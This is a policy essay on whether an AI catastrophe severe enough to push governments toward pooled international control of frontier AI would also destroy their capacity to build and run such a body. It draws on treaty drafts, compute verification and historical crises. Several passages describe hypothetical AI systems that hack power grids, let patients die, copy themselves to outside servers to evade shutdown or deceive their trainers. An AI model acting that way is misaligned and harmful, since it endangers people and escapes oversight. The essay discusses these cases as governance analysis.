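# Governments' remaining capacity to act after a severe AI catastrophe

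## Why a disaster that persuades governments might also disable them

An AI disaster large enough to persuade governments to place the most advanced AI under joint international control might also destroy what they would need to do so, or leave the AI systems that caused it still running. This possibility weakens the expectation, held by some people who work on AI governance, that states will take this step only after a disaster.

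AI agents are programs, built on large AI models, that carry out long tasks on their own by operating computers and other software. Suppose that many agents under nobody's control break into the systems that run the electricity grids of several countries, including the United States and China, and keep the power off for weeks. Mobile networks fail once their backup batteries run down. Shops cannot take card payments, hospitals ration fuel for their generators, and thousands of people die. By the third week, the leaders of the affected countries agree that no state should keep developing such AI systems alone and that a single international institution should take over the work.

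Governments now have to build a response while their negotiators can reach each other only occasionally, the engineers who understand the AI agents are busy restoring power, finance ministries do not know what they can spend, and nobody can prove that the agents are gone. If the blackout had lasted only two days, all of these people would have been available, but their leaders might have treated it as a cyberattack and changed nothing.

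*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train and run it on *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. *Pooling* happens when states give up separate control of frontier AI development and place it under one shared authority. The *joint body* is the international institution that would hold the pooled control. Pooling goes much further than a treaty under which each state keeps its own programme and promises to run it carefully. No joint body exists, but some proposals cover parts of its role. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have states halt work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until they can develop it safely.

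A *warning shot* is an event that makes extreme AI risk plain to governments and the public without being globally fatal. The blackout would count, and so might an alarming laboratory result that hurts nobody. *Severity* is the harm an event does, in deaths, economic loss and lost services. *Remaining capacity* is what governments can still decide, communicate, pay for, verify and enforce afterwards.

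### The argument

The trouble in the invented case generalises into an argument with four premises:

1. In normal times, rivalry between the main AI states blocks pooling.
2. Only severe harm would remove the block.
3. Severe harm reduces governments' capacity to act.
4. A joint body needs that capacity, both to come into being and to work.

If all four hold, a disaster can be too small to persuade governments or too large for them to respond to, and there may be little or no range of severity in between.

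*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, gives specific reasons for the rivalry in premise 1. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to bind them by international agreement. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders how it trains its models or reveal their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Both governments also believe that winning the race would bring a decisive national advantage and that losing it would be gravely dangerous.

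History supports premise 2, that only severe harm would remove the block. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) calls it a harsh truth that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis", and gives the League of Nations, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. This pattern shows that crisis has usually come before such change, but not that crisis is necessary for it.

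Premises 3 and 4 are close to common sense, and the main dispute is about how much capacity a disaster would destroy and how much governments would need. A joint body needs members who can meet, agree on what happened, pay inspectors, let them into data centres and punish a state that cheats. All of this depends on electricity, networks, skilled people and public consent. But a disaster might cut a government's capacity by a tenth and leave plenty for the job, which is why the conclusion includes the word "may".

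### Two thresholds

Whether the argument has any force depends on two levels of severity. The *forcing threshold* is the lowest severity at which the main AI states would accept pooling. The *disabling threshold* is the severity above which governments can no longer build or run a joint body. Both terms are coined here because the literature has no settled names for these levels.

The argument matters little if the disabling threshold, at which governments can no longer build a joint body, is far above the forcing threshold, at which they become willing to build one. It is still sound in that case, but plenty of disasters would persuade governments and leave them able to act. It matters only if the two thresholds are close together, like the effective and toxic doses of some drugs, or if governments would lose the ability to build the body before they gained the will.

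The range of disasters that would persuade governments to act without disabling them is probably narrower than it looks when each government is considered alone. A joint body would need at least the United States and China, so the disaster would have to persuade the more reluctant of the two without disabling the more fragile. The location of the harm also matters, because a blackout confined to Europe would leave both powers fully able to build a joint body but might not persuade them to.

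Severity is also a crude measure, because a pandemic and a grid failure that kill the same number of people leave governments with very different means of responding. Both thresholds can vary too. A public that already fears AI needs less convincing, and a government with spare equipment can absorb more damage.

### Hopes and doubts about crises

In the same Chatham House paper that describes the deadlock, Wilkinson and colleagues make the hopeful argument that an AI crisis could briefly lead states to accept what they had refused before, because crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". A veto here is the power of anyone who stands to lose from a measure, such as a legislature, an industry lobby or a foreign government, to stop it. In an emergency, a few people hold most of the authority and can bypass this opposition. The period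 ends when attention drifts, old interests regroup or another crisis arrives.

The paper qualifies its own case by comparing successes, such as the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl, with the failure to build much after COVID-19. It finds that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. This is a problem for pooling, because a joint body would be almost entirely new.

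They also expect the best results where harm hits all the major powers equally, since no government can then shift the blame or hope to profit from a rival's trouble. This is a persuasive account of why governments would want to act, but equal harm is the worst distribution for their capacity to act because it leaves no undamaged power to lend engineers or money to the others. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from the 2008 financial crisis, which did not disable basic infrastructure such as electricity.

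Other writers doubt that a disaster would persuade governments of the right thing, even if it left them able to act. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines that lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this kind of confusion is the default. She argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know it would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next.

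Her example, also invented, is a scattered disaster that people could easily miss. A blackout across several countries would be obvious, but people might well blame it on a hostile state. To trace it to AI agents, investigators need computer logs, working networks and specialists with time to spare. A disaster that takes those away makes its own cause harder to prove, so it raises the forcing threshold while reducing governments' capacity to act.

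In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last second. They conclude that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that the public may draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for instance, AI companies could plead for permission to hurry ahead with AI that defends against pandemics.

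They distrust shocks in general, and point out that even COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research. But they also allow that politicians who already want a ban on superintelligence could use a minor disaster to get one. Like Elmore, they think the outcome depends mostly on what people believe beforehand. If they are right, the forcing threshold could be quite low for a government that has thought the issue through in advance, and may not exist for one that has not.

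A government could also keep its electricity, money and staff and still act too late. Some people in the AI safety community argue that the events most likely to convince doubters, such as an AI system taking over a data centre or copying itself to outside servers and evading shutdown, require abilities that could already make the system impossible to bring back under control. They warn that people might unknowingly pass a point of no return, after which a final catastrophe can no longer be averted, long before any great harm appears.

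This is an argument about what could happen, and events could also go better. For example, security staff might catch a weaker system plainly trying to escape. The argument does show that the severity of an event is a poor guide to how much time is left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a related distinction between AI catastrophes that humanity would probably survive and a permanent loss of human power to AI systems. There would still be a government to persuade only after the first kind.

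### Persuasion without damage

Premise 2 is the easiest of the four to dispute. If a demonstration or a near miss could persuade governments, they would still have their full capacity to act, and the disabling threshold would hardly matter.

There is some evidence that people could be persuaded of the danger without a disaster. ChatGPT's release hurt nobody, yet Elmore treats it as an exemplary warning shot. It showed a computer holding a conversation, which most people had believed computers could not do, and within months she had left a job in another field to found PauseAI US. A larger example is the alarm of September 2026, which *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces largely to things people said. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment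 science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international cooperation to pace frontier AI development.

Governments responded to the risk of an AI catastrophe even though none had happened. By mid-September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) confirm that Washington and Beijing then agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI.

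This is real movement, but it is far from pooling, since a hotline leaves each state in full control of its own AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen commitment would work, and that Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) likewise saw a shared risk overshadowed by competition between the two countries. Persuasion seems to come in degrees. Warnings were enough to bring about talks, which require little of either state, but nobody has yet tested whether they could persuade a state to surrender its national AI programme. Even Chesterman, who holds that big institutional change needs a crisis, adds in a footnote that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Claude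 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were showing signs of changing governments' calculations by mid-2026.

The writer Gwern, quoted in a reader's comment on Elmore's essay, argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone so inclined can take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Early misbehaviour by AI also tends to look inept, or even endearing. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, the developers patched it and the public turned it into a joke. Elmore gives an example from AI safety, where people had long expected to treat proof of a model deceiving its trainers as a reason to shut development down. When an experiment at Anthropic produced something like that proof, they argued over whether it counted, and the opportunity to act on it passed.

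So premise 2 is too strong. The claim that severe harm is the thing most likely to remove the block is easier to defend, and it is still a problem for anyone who plans to wait for the harm. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that they have already had at least one.

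### Wanting to cooperate and being able to

All of this assumes that a bad enough event would make states want to cooperate. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal reason to doubt it. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the rival gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it fails, and the ruin costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

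- going first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- going second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player stops waiting once going first is worth as much as going second. The ruin term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when they are set equal, leaving *V* = *I* / (*π*(1 − 2*S*)), which does not contain *D*. A planner who counted both players' losses and left the rival no share of the prize would wait until *V* = (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

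In a made-up example with *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *S* = 0, the racers deploy when the prize reaches 12.5, whether the loss from ruin (*D*) is 100 or 1,000. The planner would wait for a prize of 62.5 in the first case and 512.5 in the second. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of *D* therefore changes what the players should do without changing their behaviour. If each player also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, Tan expects the shock to speed up the race.

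The result depends on the assumption that waiting protects nobody, because the rival will deploy anyway and its failure would ruin both. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race has begun. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. A halt in which each side could check the other's compliance would move the players partway back towards that pre-race position.

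Willingness and capacity are therefore separate, and a state could fail for lack of either one. A government with every ministry intact may keep racing, while the leaders in the invented blackout no longer want to race but cannot assemble a delegation. Tan's remedies also depend on capacity. In Tan's account, a warning shot can work if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs of the race. They might require a developer to post a deposit that it loses if it deploys an uncertified system, or guarantee the loser of the race a share of the prize. Such deposits need independent certifiers, someone trustworthy to hold the money, and a way for each side to monitor the other's chips. Governments would have to set all of that up after the disaster, with whatever staff, power and money they had left.

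## What governments need intact to build a joint body

Premise 4 of the argument is that a joint body needs governments whose capacity has survived, which is hard to test unless "capacity" is defined. A government could still sign a treaty after losing half its electricity, but even with full power it might have nobody left who can tell what a data centre is computing. Published proposals for controlling AI internationally make the term more specific by setting out who must do what and by when. Each of those duties depends on people, records or machines that a disaster could take away.

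One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. The halt it describes involves no shared AI programme, so it stops short of full pooling. Companies would keep their chips, and the United States and China would each run their own checks. But an international body would gain the power to refuse large training runs, which is much of what a joint body would have to do. The draft articles require eight capacities: lawful decision-makers, secure links between capitals, technical experts, records of where chips are, inspectors, means of enforcement, money, and domestic consent.

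### What the draft agreement asks for

The scheme starts with the United States and China as the only members of an Executive Council. The Council takes decisions by consensus, appoints a Director-General and adopts a budget that its members fund. The Director-General heads a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff set standards and coordinate inspections. To take part, each country needs someone who can lawfully commit it, a treasury that can send money abroad and the ability to answer messages promptly. A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification, so a government that had lost contact with its own data centres would look much like one that was hiding a violation.

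Because frontier training takes thousands of chips, the draft agreement works mainly by controlling them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) and bring it into a declared facility. The state must also submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule also covers organizations much smaller than the big companies.

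An appendix sets deadlines of one day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, 10 days for those above 1,000 and 100 days for those above 100. It allows two years for the smallest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the main text. The searchers would go through several years of sales records, interview technicians and visit suspicious buildings. They could meet the first deadline only if the authorities had been tracking large clusters before the agreement took effect.

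Existing records would give governments a partial start on locating AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites. A government with legal powers could do much better, but largely by asking the owners, who would need to still have their records and staff.

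Satellites alone can find large data centres, because above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. To find these smaller clusters, a state depends on electricity bills, sales records and informants inside the other country. A damaged state is therefore harder for its rival to check, even if the rival is undamaged.

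Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to monitor how they are used. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs above 10²² need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility. Verification includes cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This monitoring depends on open airports, powered cameras, and experts who can read the measurements.

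As a cruder fallback, if the Technical Body cannot be sure what some chips are doing, their operators must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off takes far less expertise than working out what it is computing. It still needs inspectors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive.

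Enforcement requires the most from governments. When the Council calls for an inspection, a state must open the suspected site within 24 hours to a team that both the accuser and the accused have approved. If a state or company keeps trying to build superintelligence, the other parties can move from sanctions to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. They need working banks and customs services to impose sanctions, and obedient armed forces to carry out strikes.

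Governments also need legal authority over their own companies. The draft suggests that the United States could take private chips by eminent domain, which means paying the owners and facing them in court. A domestic agency in each country would have to track researchers and punish forbidden work. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track if the personnel files survive.

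Three of the same researchers had already examined the tools for such a halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded each measure by technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. Each measure also depends on ordinary systems that the grades take for granted:

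| Measure | Readiness | Working systems it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Sales databases of makers and distributors, customs records |
| Periodic data-centre inspections | High | Trained inspectors, flights, visas, officials to receive them |
| Continuous data-centre monitoring | High | Resident inspectors or powered cameras, secure data links |
| Shutting chip factories and proving it | High | Authority over the owners, satellites, electricity data |
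| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium | Freight, spare data-centre space, legal power over private property |
| Restricting chip-making equipment | Medium | Export licensing, customs, agreement among supplier countries |
| Securing model weights | Medium | Security staff, company networks free of intruders |
| Banning research that makes AI cheaper to train | Medium | Lawmakers, courts, experts who can draw the line |
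| Location tracking built into chips | Low | New or modified chips, factories to make them, networks to report over |

Many of the measures that are ready now are among those that need the most labour and travel. Chips that reported their own location would greatly reduce both, but nobody has a working prototype. A grade of "high" for inspections also does not show that inspectors could work in a country whose airports are closed.

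### Stopping, checking and building together

How much capacity a government needs depends on the task. Agreeing to stop frontier AI development is the easiest task, verifying that everyone has stopped is harder, and running a shared AI project is harder still.

| Capacity | Agreeing to stop | Verifying the stop | Running a shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful decision-makers | A leader or successor who can commit the state | Officials who can approve an inspection at short notice | A board that can settle budgets, goals and secrecy for years |
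| Secure links between capitals | One channel that both sides trust | Regular traffic among capitals, inspectors and sites | Fast, protected links among laboratories and data centres |
| Technical experts | A few advisers | Staff who can tell permitted computing from forbidden | Many of the best AI researchers and engineers |
| Chip records | A list of the largest sites | A register that includes small clusters | The same register, and control of new supply |
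| Inspectors | None at first | Teams with access to every declared facility | Resident security and audit staff |
| Means of enforcement | Orders to a few domestic companies | Searches, sanctions and, at the limit, force | The same, against anyone who starts a rival project |
| Money | Very little | A steady budget and compensation for owners | The cost of frontier data centres and their staff |
| Domestic consent | Tolerance of an emergency order | New laws and probably ratification | Lasting support for giving up the national programme |

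In the hypothetical blackout, the American and Chinese leaders could probably manage the first task in the third week. They would need one reliable communication channel and the power to give orders to a few companies. Many of those companies' data centres would already be without mains electricity. Neither country could spare the engineers for a shared laboratory.

Barnett and colleagues describe one form of stopping, a moratorium on making new AI chips, that rival states could verify with little help from each other. These chips come from a few dozen highly advanced factories, and states could use satellite images, for example, to confirm that the factories were idle. After a disaster, however, the moratorium would do nothing about chips that already exist or any dangerous system running on them.

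They also outline a plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", for governments that wait until AI has done substantial harm. It starts with an emergency response, which might include shutting down rogue systems, followed by worldwide monitoring of compute. This plan fits the situation discussed here better than the November draft does. The November draft concentrates on training because its drafters judged that the AI systems of mid-2025 were not obviously capable enough to do dangerous research by themselves. After a catastrophe, a dangerous system would probably already exist. Inspectors would then have to monitor what trained systems were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which the drafters say would require more invasive measures.

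*An international project to develop AGI*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a shared project with a monopoly on building artificial general intelligence. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned the first global satellite communications system. Another Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, calls Intelsat a proof of concept for countries jointly building a technology of commercial and strategic importance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is much less hopeful about the two countries that matter most.

 

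That paper, from 2025, notes that European countries pooled their money for CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, because accelerators had become very expensive. Frontier AI also has high fixed costs, but it is a strategic asset in a way that a particle accelerator is not, and the paper concludes that a project joining the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable". That conclusion applies to undamaged countries. A disaster might make cost-sharing more attractive to both, but would also leave each with less to contribute.

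### Lost days and lost years

Damage matters less if governments can repair it before they need whatever broke. Arms control has usually been slow. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic missiles opened in 1969 and produced a treaty in 1972. START, the later treaty that cut both arsenals, was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation and entered into force three years later. Losing telephones for two weeks would matter very little in negotiations this long.

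Whether an outage prevents governments from building a joint body depends roughly on three lengths of time: how long a government needs to regain its capacity (*R*), how long negotiations take (*N*), and how long governments stay willing (*W*). If talks cannot begin until capacity returns, a joint body is possible only if *R* + *N* ≤ *W*. If repair and talks can happen at the same time, *R* and *N* must each be no longer than *W*.

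Suppose governments' willingness to build a joint body lasts a year. If negotiation takes five months, about as long as states needed to adopt two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl, governments can spend up to seven months on repairs before they start talking. If it takes three years, as the first missile talks did, diplomacy is too slow for them to succeed even if the disaster left their capacity undamaged.

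Even a short communications outage can do harm at the wrong moment. The draft agreement would send officials to the largest data centres on the first day, to stop anyone smuggling chips out. If communications then failed for two weeks, a cheat would have that long to move the chips. A government that heard nothing from its rival might also assume the rival was breaking the agreement and restart its own programme.

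Some losses would last for years. A country that lost most of its AI specialists could not train replacements in the time that political willingness would be likely to last. The drafters estimate that if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it takes to develop superintelligence. A disaster on that scale would rule out a shared project for a long time, but it would also prevent much of the development that a halt is meant to stop.

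### Measuring capacity

Governments already measure how well a country would withstand floods or epidemics. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts those methods to advanced AI and assesses three things. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm. Coping capacity is what the society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity consists of policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term. An assessor picks measurable indicators for each.

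They tried this out on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Some of the cyber indicators show how the method works:

- For vulnerability, they recorded that 97.1% of Australians use the internet.
- For coping capacity, they counted 1.8 million Australian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a stand-in for cybersecurity professionals.
- For adaptive capacity, they noted that only 15% of government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

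They could not say whether these figures were good enough, because they had neither a defined ideal nor comparable results from other countries.

The framework is a sensible start, but it omits most of what a joint body needs. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but left it out because the definitions were not yet developed enough. Their general indicators of state capacity, such as tax revenue and control of territory, are relevant to money and enforcement. None covers a hotline between capitals, a chip register, a corps of inspectors or the ability to ratify a treaty. An assessment of one country at one moment also cannot show how much capacity would survive a shock; those 1.8 million developers, for example, would be of little use if the network were down.

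*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tests it on Microsoft's public documents. The assessment covers, for instance, whether a company gives its customers tools to notice a failing agent and recover. This extension is slightly more relevant to governments than the original framework because companies hold many of the experts and records that a verification scheme would use. But it still measures how well users would cope with a failure, and a government could score well on that without being able to negotiate.

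For a joint body, an assessor could estimate how much of each of the eight capacities would survive a given disaster and how long it would take to restore what was lost. Averaging the capacities would be misleading, because a government can do a task only if *rᵢ*/*nᵢ* is at least 1 for every capacity *i*, where *rᵢ* is the surviving level of the capacity and *nᵢ* is the level the task needs. A state that kept all the money it needs for verification, 90% of the inspectors and 30% of the chip records would average 73%, but it could not do the verification because its inspectors would not know where to go.

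This rule is somewhat too strict, because one capacity can partly replace another. Satellites can make up for missing records of the biggest sites, and switching chips off can make up for a shortage of experts. The estimates would also need testing in exercises or real disruptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make societies resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

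### Founding the body first

Under Premise 4, a joint body needs capacity both to form and to work. One objection to the first half is that a few officials with a radio link and a draft text could found the body at once and build up its capacity later.

The November draft suits this approach rather well because its Council has only two members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for a 15-seat council that cannot meet without ten of its members, and a conference in which every party has a vote. Two governments would find it much easier to set up the smaller council in an emergency. But a council of two that decides by consensus stops working when either member drops out, while the larger one could lose five members and still meet.

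Governments have also made commitments well before they had the means to check them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they were still jointly developing and testing ways to verify it in 1988. National law can follow a treaty too. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and Congress passed the law applying it to American companies the next year.

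These examples show that founding a body takes little, but the founders had functioning states behind them while they built the rest. If a disaster destroyed expertise or institutions for years, the new body would exist only on paper for just as long. Its legal standing could also be shaky. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. A president can make an executive agreement without them, but a successor can usually abandon it.

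Mistrust is the larger difficulty. The November agreement rejects voluntary declarations because it expects Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A promise made by radio would meet the same suspicion, with fewer ways to resolve it. If neither side could check the other, each would have reason to keep a secret programme going as insurance.

Two badly damaged governments could found a joint body, but they could not make it work until they had regained much of what they had lost. The first half of premise 4 is therefore weak, though the second half is strong. In the meantime, the body could cover the chip factories and the largest data centres, which each side can see from orbit. The drafters considered starting with the largest clusters and working down, but warned that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

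Delay would also make the job harder. The drafters cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If that trend continues, a system that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years, and satellites cannot reliably pick out a data centre that small.

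## What earlier disasters show about damage and new institutions

If severe harm reduces governments' capacity to act, as premise 3 holds, the worst disasters should have produced few new international institutions. The Second World War looks like an obvious counterexample, since the United Nations was created in response to it. Less destructive crises varied widely in their results, and states did not give up more authority when the damage was greater.

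| Event | Damage | Who could still act | What governments built, and how fast | Authority they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Severe, mostly in one region | Every government, and an existing agency in Vienna | Two conventions in five months | Duties to warn neighbours and answer requests for help |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Almost none yet | Every government | A binding protocol in just over two years | Control over making and trading certain chemicals |
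| Financial crisis, 2008 | Bank failures and frozen credit worldwide | Every major government | A coordinating board in seven months, bank standards in about two years | None in law |
| Second World War | Tens of millions dead, much of Europe and East Asia in ruins | The United States above all | The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by the end of 1945 | Some for most states, very little for the five with a veto |
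| Atomic bombs, 1945 | Two Japanese cities destroyed | The United States and the Soviet Union | Nothing; the Baruch Plan was dead by early 1947 | None |

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), an assessment by eight UN organisations and the three worst-hit countries, reports that the authorities moved 116,000 people out that spring and summer and another 220,000 in later years. More than five million people lived on land that officials classed as contaminated. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports that fewer than 50 deaths were clearly due to radiation by mid-2005 and that the total could eventually reach up to 4,000. GreenFacts' *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* puts the cost over two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars.

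The Soviet state kept functioning throughout the Chernobyl disaster. It emptied Pripyat, a city of about 50,000 people, within 40 hours of the accident, and about 350,000 soldiers, plant staff and others worked on the clean-up in 1986 and 1987. Other European governments had to deal with contaminated milk and vegetables, but the accident did not hinder their diplomats.

Those diplomats could also work through an existing organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna that already had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Its board called for two agreements on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and settled both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months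 to the day after the explosion. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

The speed is less surprising because the states promised so little. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state whose accident could send dangerous radiation across a border must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk, then supply details that help them protect people. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional. A state can exempt itself from the clauses on settling disputes, and it can leave on a year's notice. The companion convention lets a state ask for help after an accident, but other states need only say whether they can provide it. The requesting state normally directs the helpers within its territory.

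No government gave up any control over its reactors. The meeting that adopted the conventions also declared each country responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. The IAEA's expert teams, which had been visiting power stations since 1983, could still only make recommendations, though Fischer considers their visits influential. The teams made 6 visits in 1986 and 11 in 1989, and by the end of 1995 they had been to all but three of the member states with working reactors.

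Chernobyl is good evidence that a shock can get governments to agree on a treaty quickly when a suitable agency already exists. It provides little evidence that a shock can make them pool control, or of how much capacity a joint body needs, since a state needs only a working telephone and a willing official to warn its neighbours.

The cause was also easy to establish, because the evidence reached places that the accident had not disabled and the Soviet government did not control. Workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected the radiation on 28 April, before Moscow had admitted the accident, and other countries could trace the fallout to a Soviet reactor.

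Severity alone does not explain why the Chernobyl accident led to new international conventions in 1986. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, yet they led only to a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in the law.

Chernobyl may have done more damage to the Soviet state later. Fischer warns that any judgement of its political effects is speculative, but thinks it may have deepened distrust of authority, encouraged nationalism in the worst-hit republics outside Russia and burdened an already overstrained economy. If the accident did contribute to the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991, a government can still be able to negotiate after a catastrophe, then weaken during the years when a new institution most needs its support.

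### The ozone hole

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 in response to a crisis that had hurt hardly anyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry delayed most regulation for a decade. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Just over two years later, governments agreed in the protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

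States gave up more authority under the Montreal Protocol than they had after Chernobyl. The protocol limited each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption could also tighten the limits on substances the protocol already covered. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them. Governments have since phased out about 98% of these substances compared with 1990 levels.

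Governments accepted binding limits, and a way of tightening them by majority vote, because of measurements and forecasts. This is further evidence against premise 2, that only severe harm would remove the block on pooling.

However, governments had begun working on the problem well before scientists announced the ozone hole. The UN Environment Programme had been running talks for years, and governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the announcement. DuPont, the American company that led the CFC business, had developed profitable alternatives and came to support controls. That made it easier for the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to push for a strong treaty.

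When governments agreed to phase out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, none expected a lead in refrigerants to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the rivalry that blocks pooling in frontier AI was missing. Giving up CFCs was also a fairly small sacrifice because substitutes could do the same job, whereas a state that gives up its own frontier AI programme has no equivalent to switch to. The ozone case shows that a warning without damage can be enough when the sacrifice is small, but it doesn't show that a warning would be enough for AI.

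### The 2008 financial crisis

In 2008, losses on American mortgages spread through the world's banks until they almost stopped lending to one another. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that assets worldwide lost more than $2 trillion in value. All the major economies suffered at once, but their finance ministries and central banks kept their staff, offices and computers. They also had an unusual advantage over a grid operator that has lost its transformers, because the system was short of money and central banks can create money.

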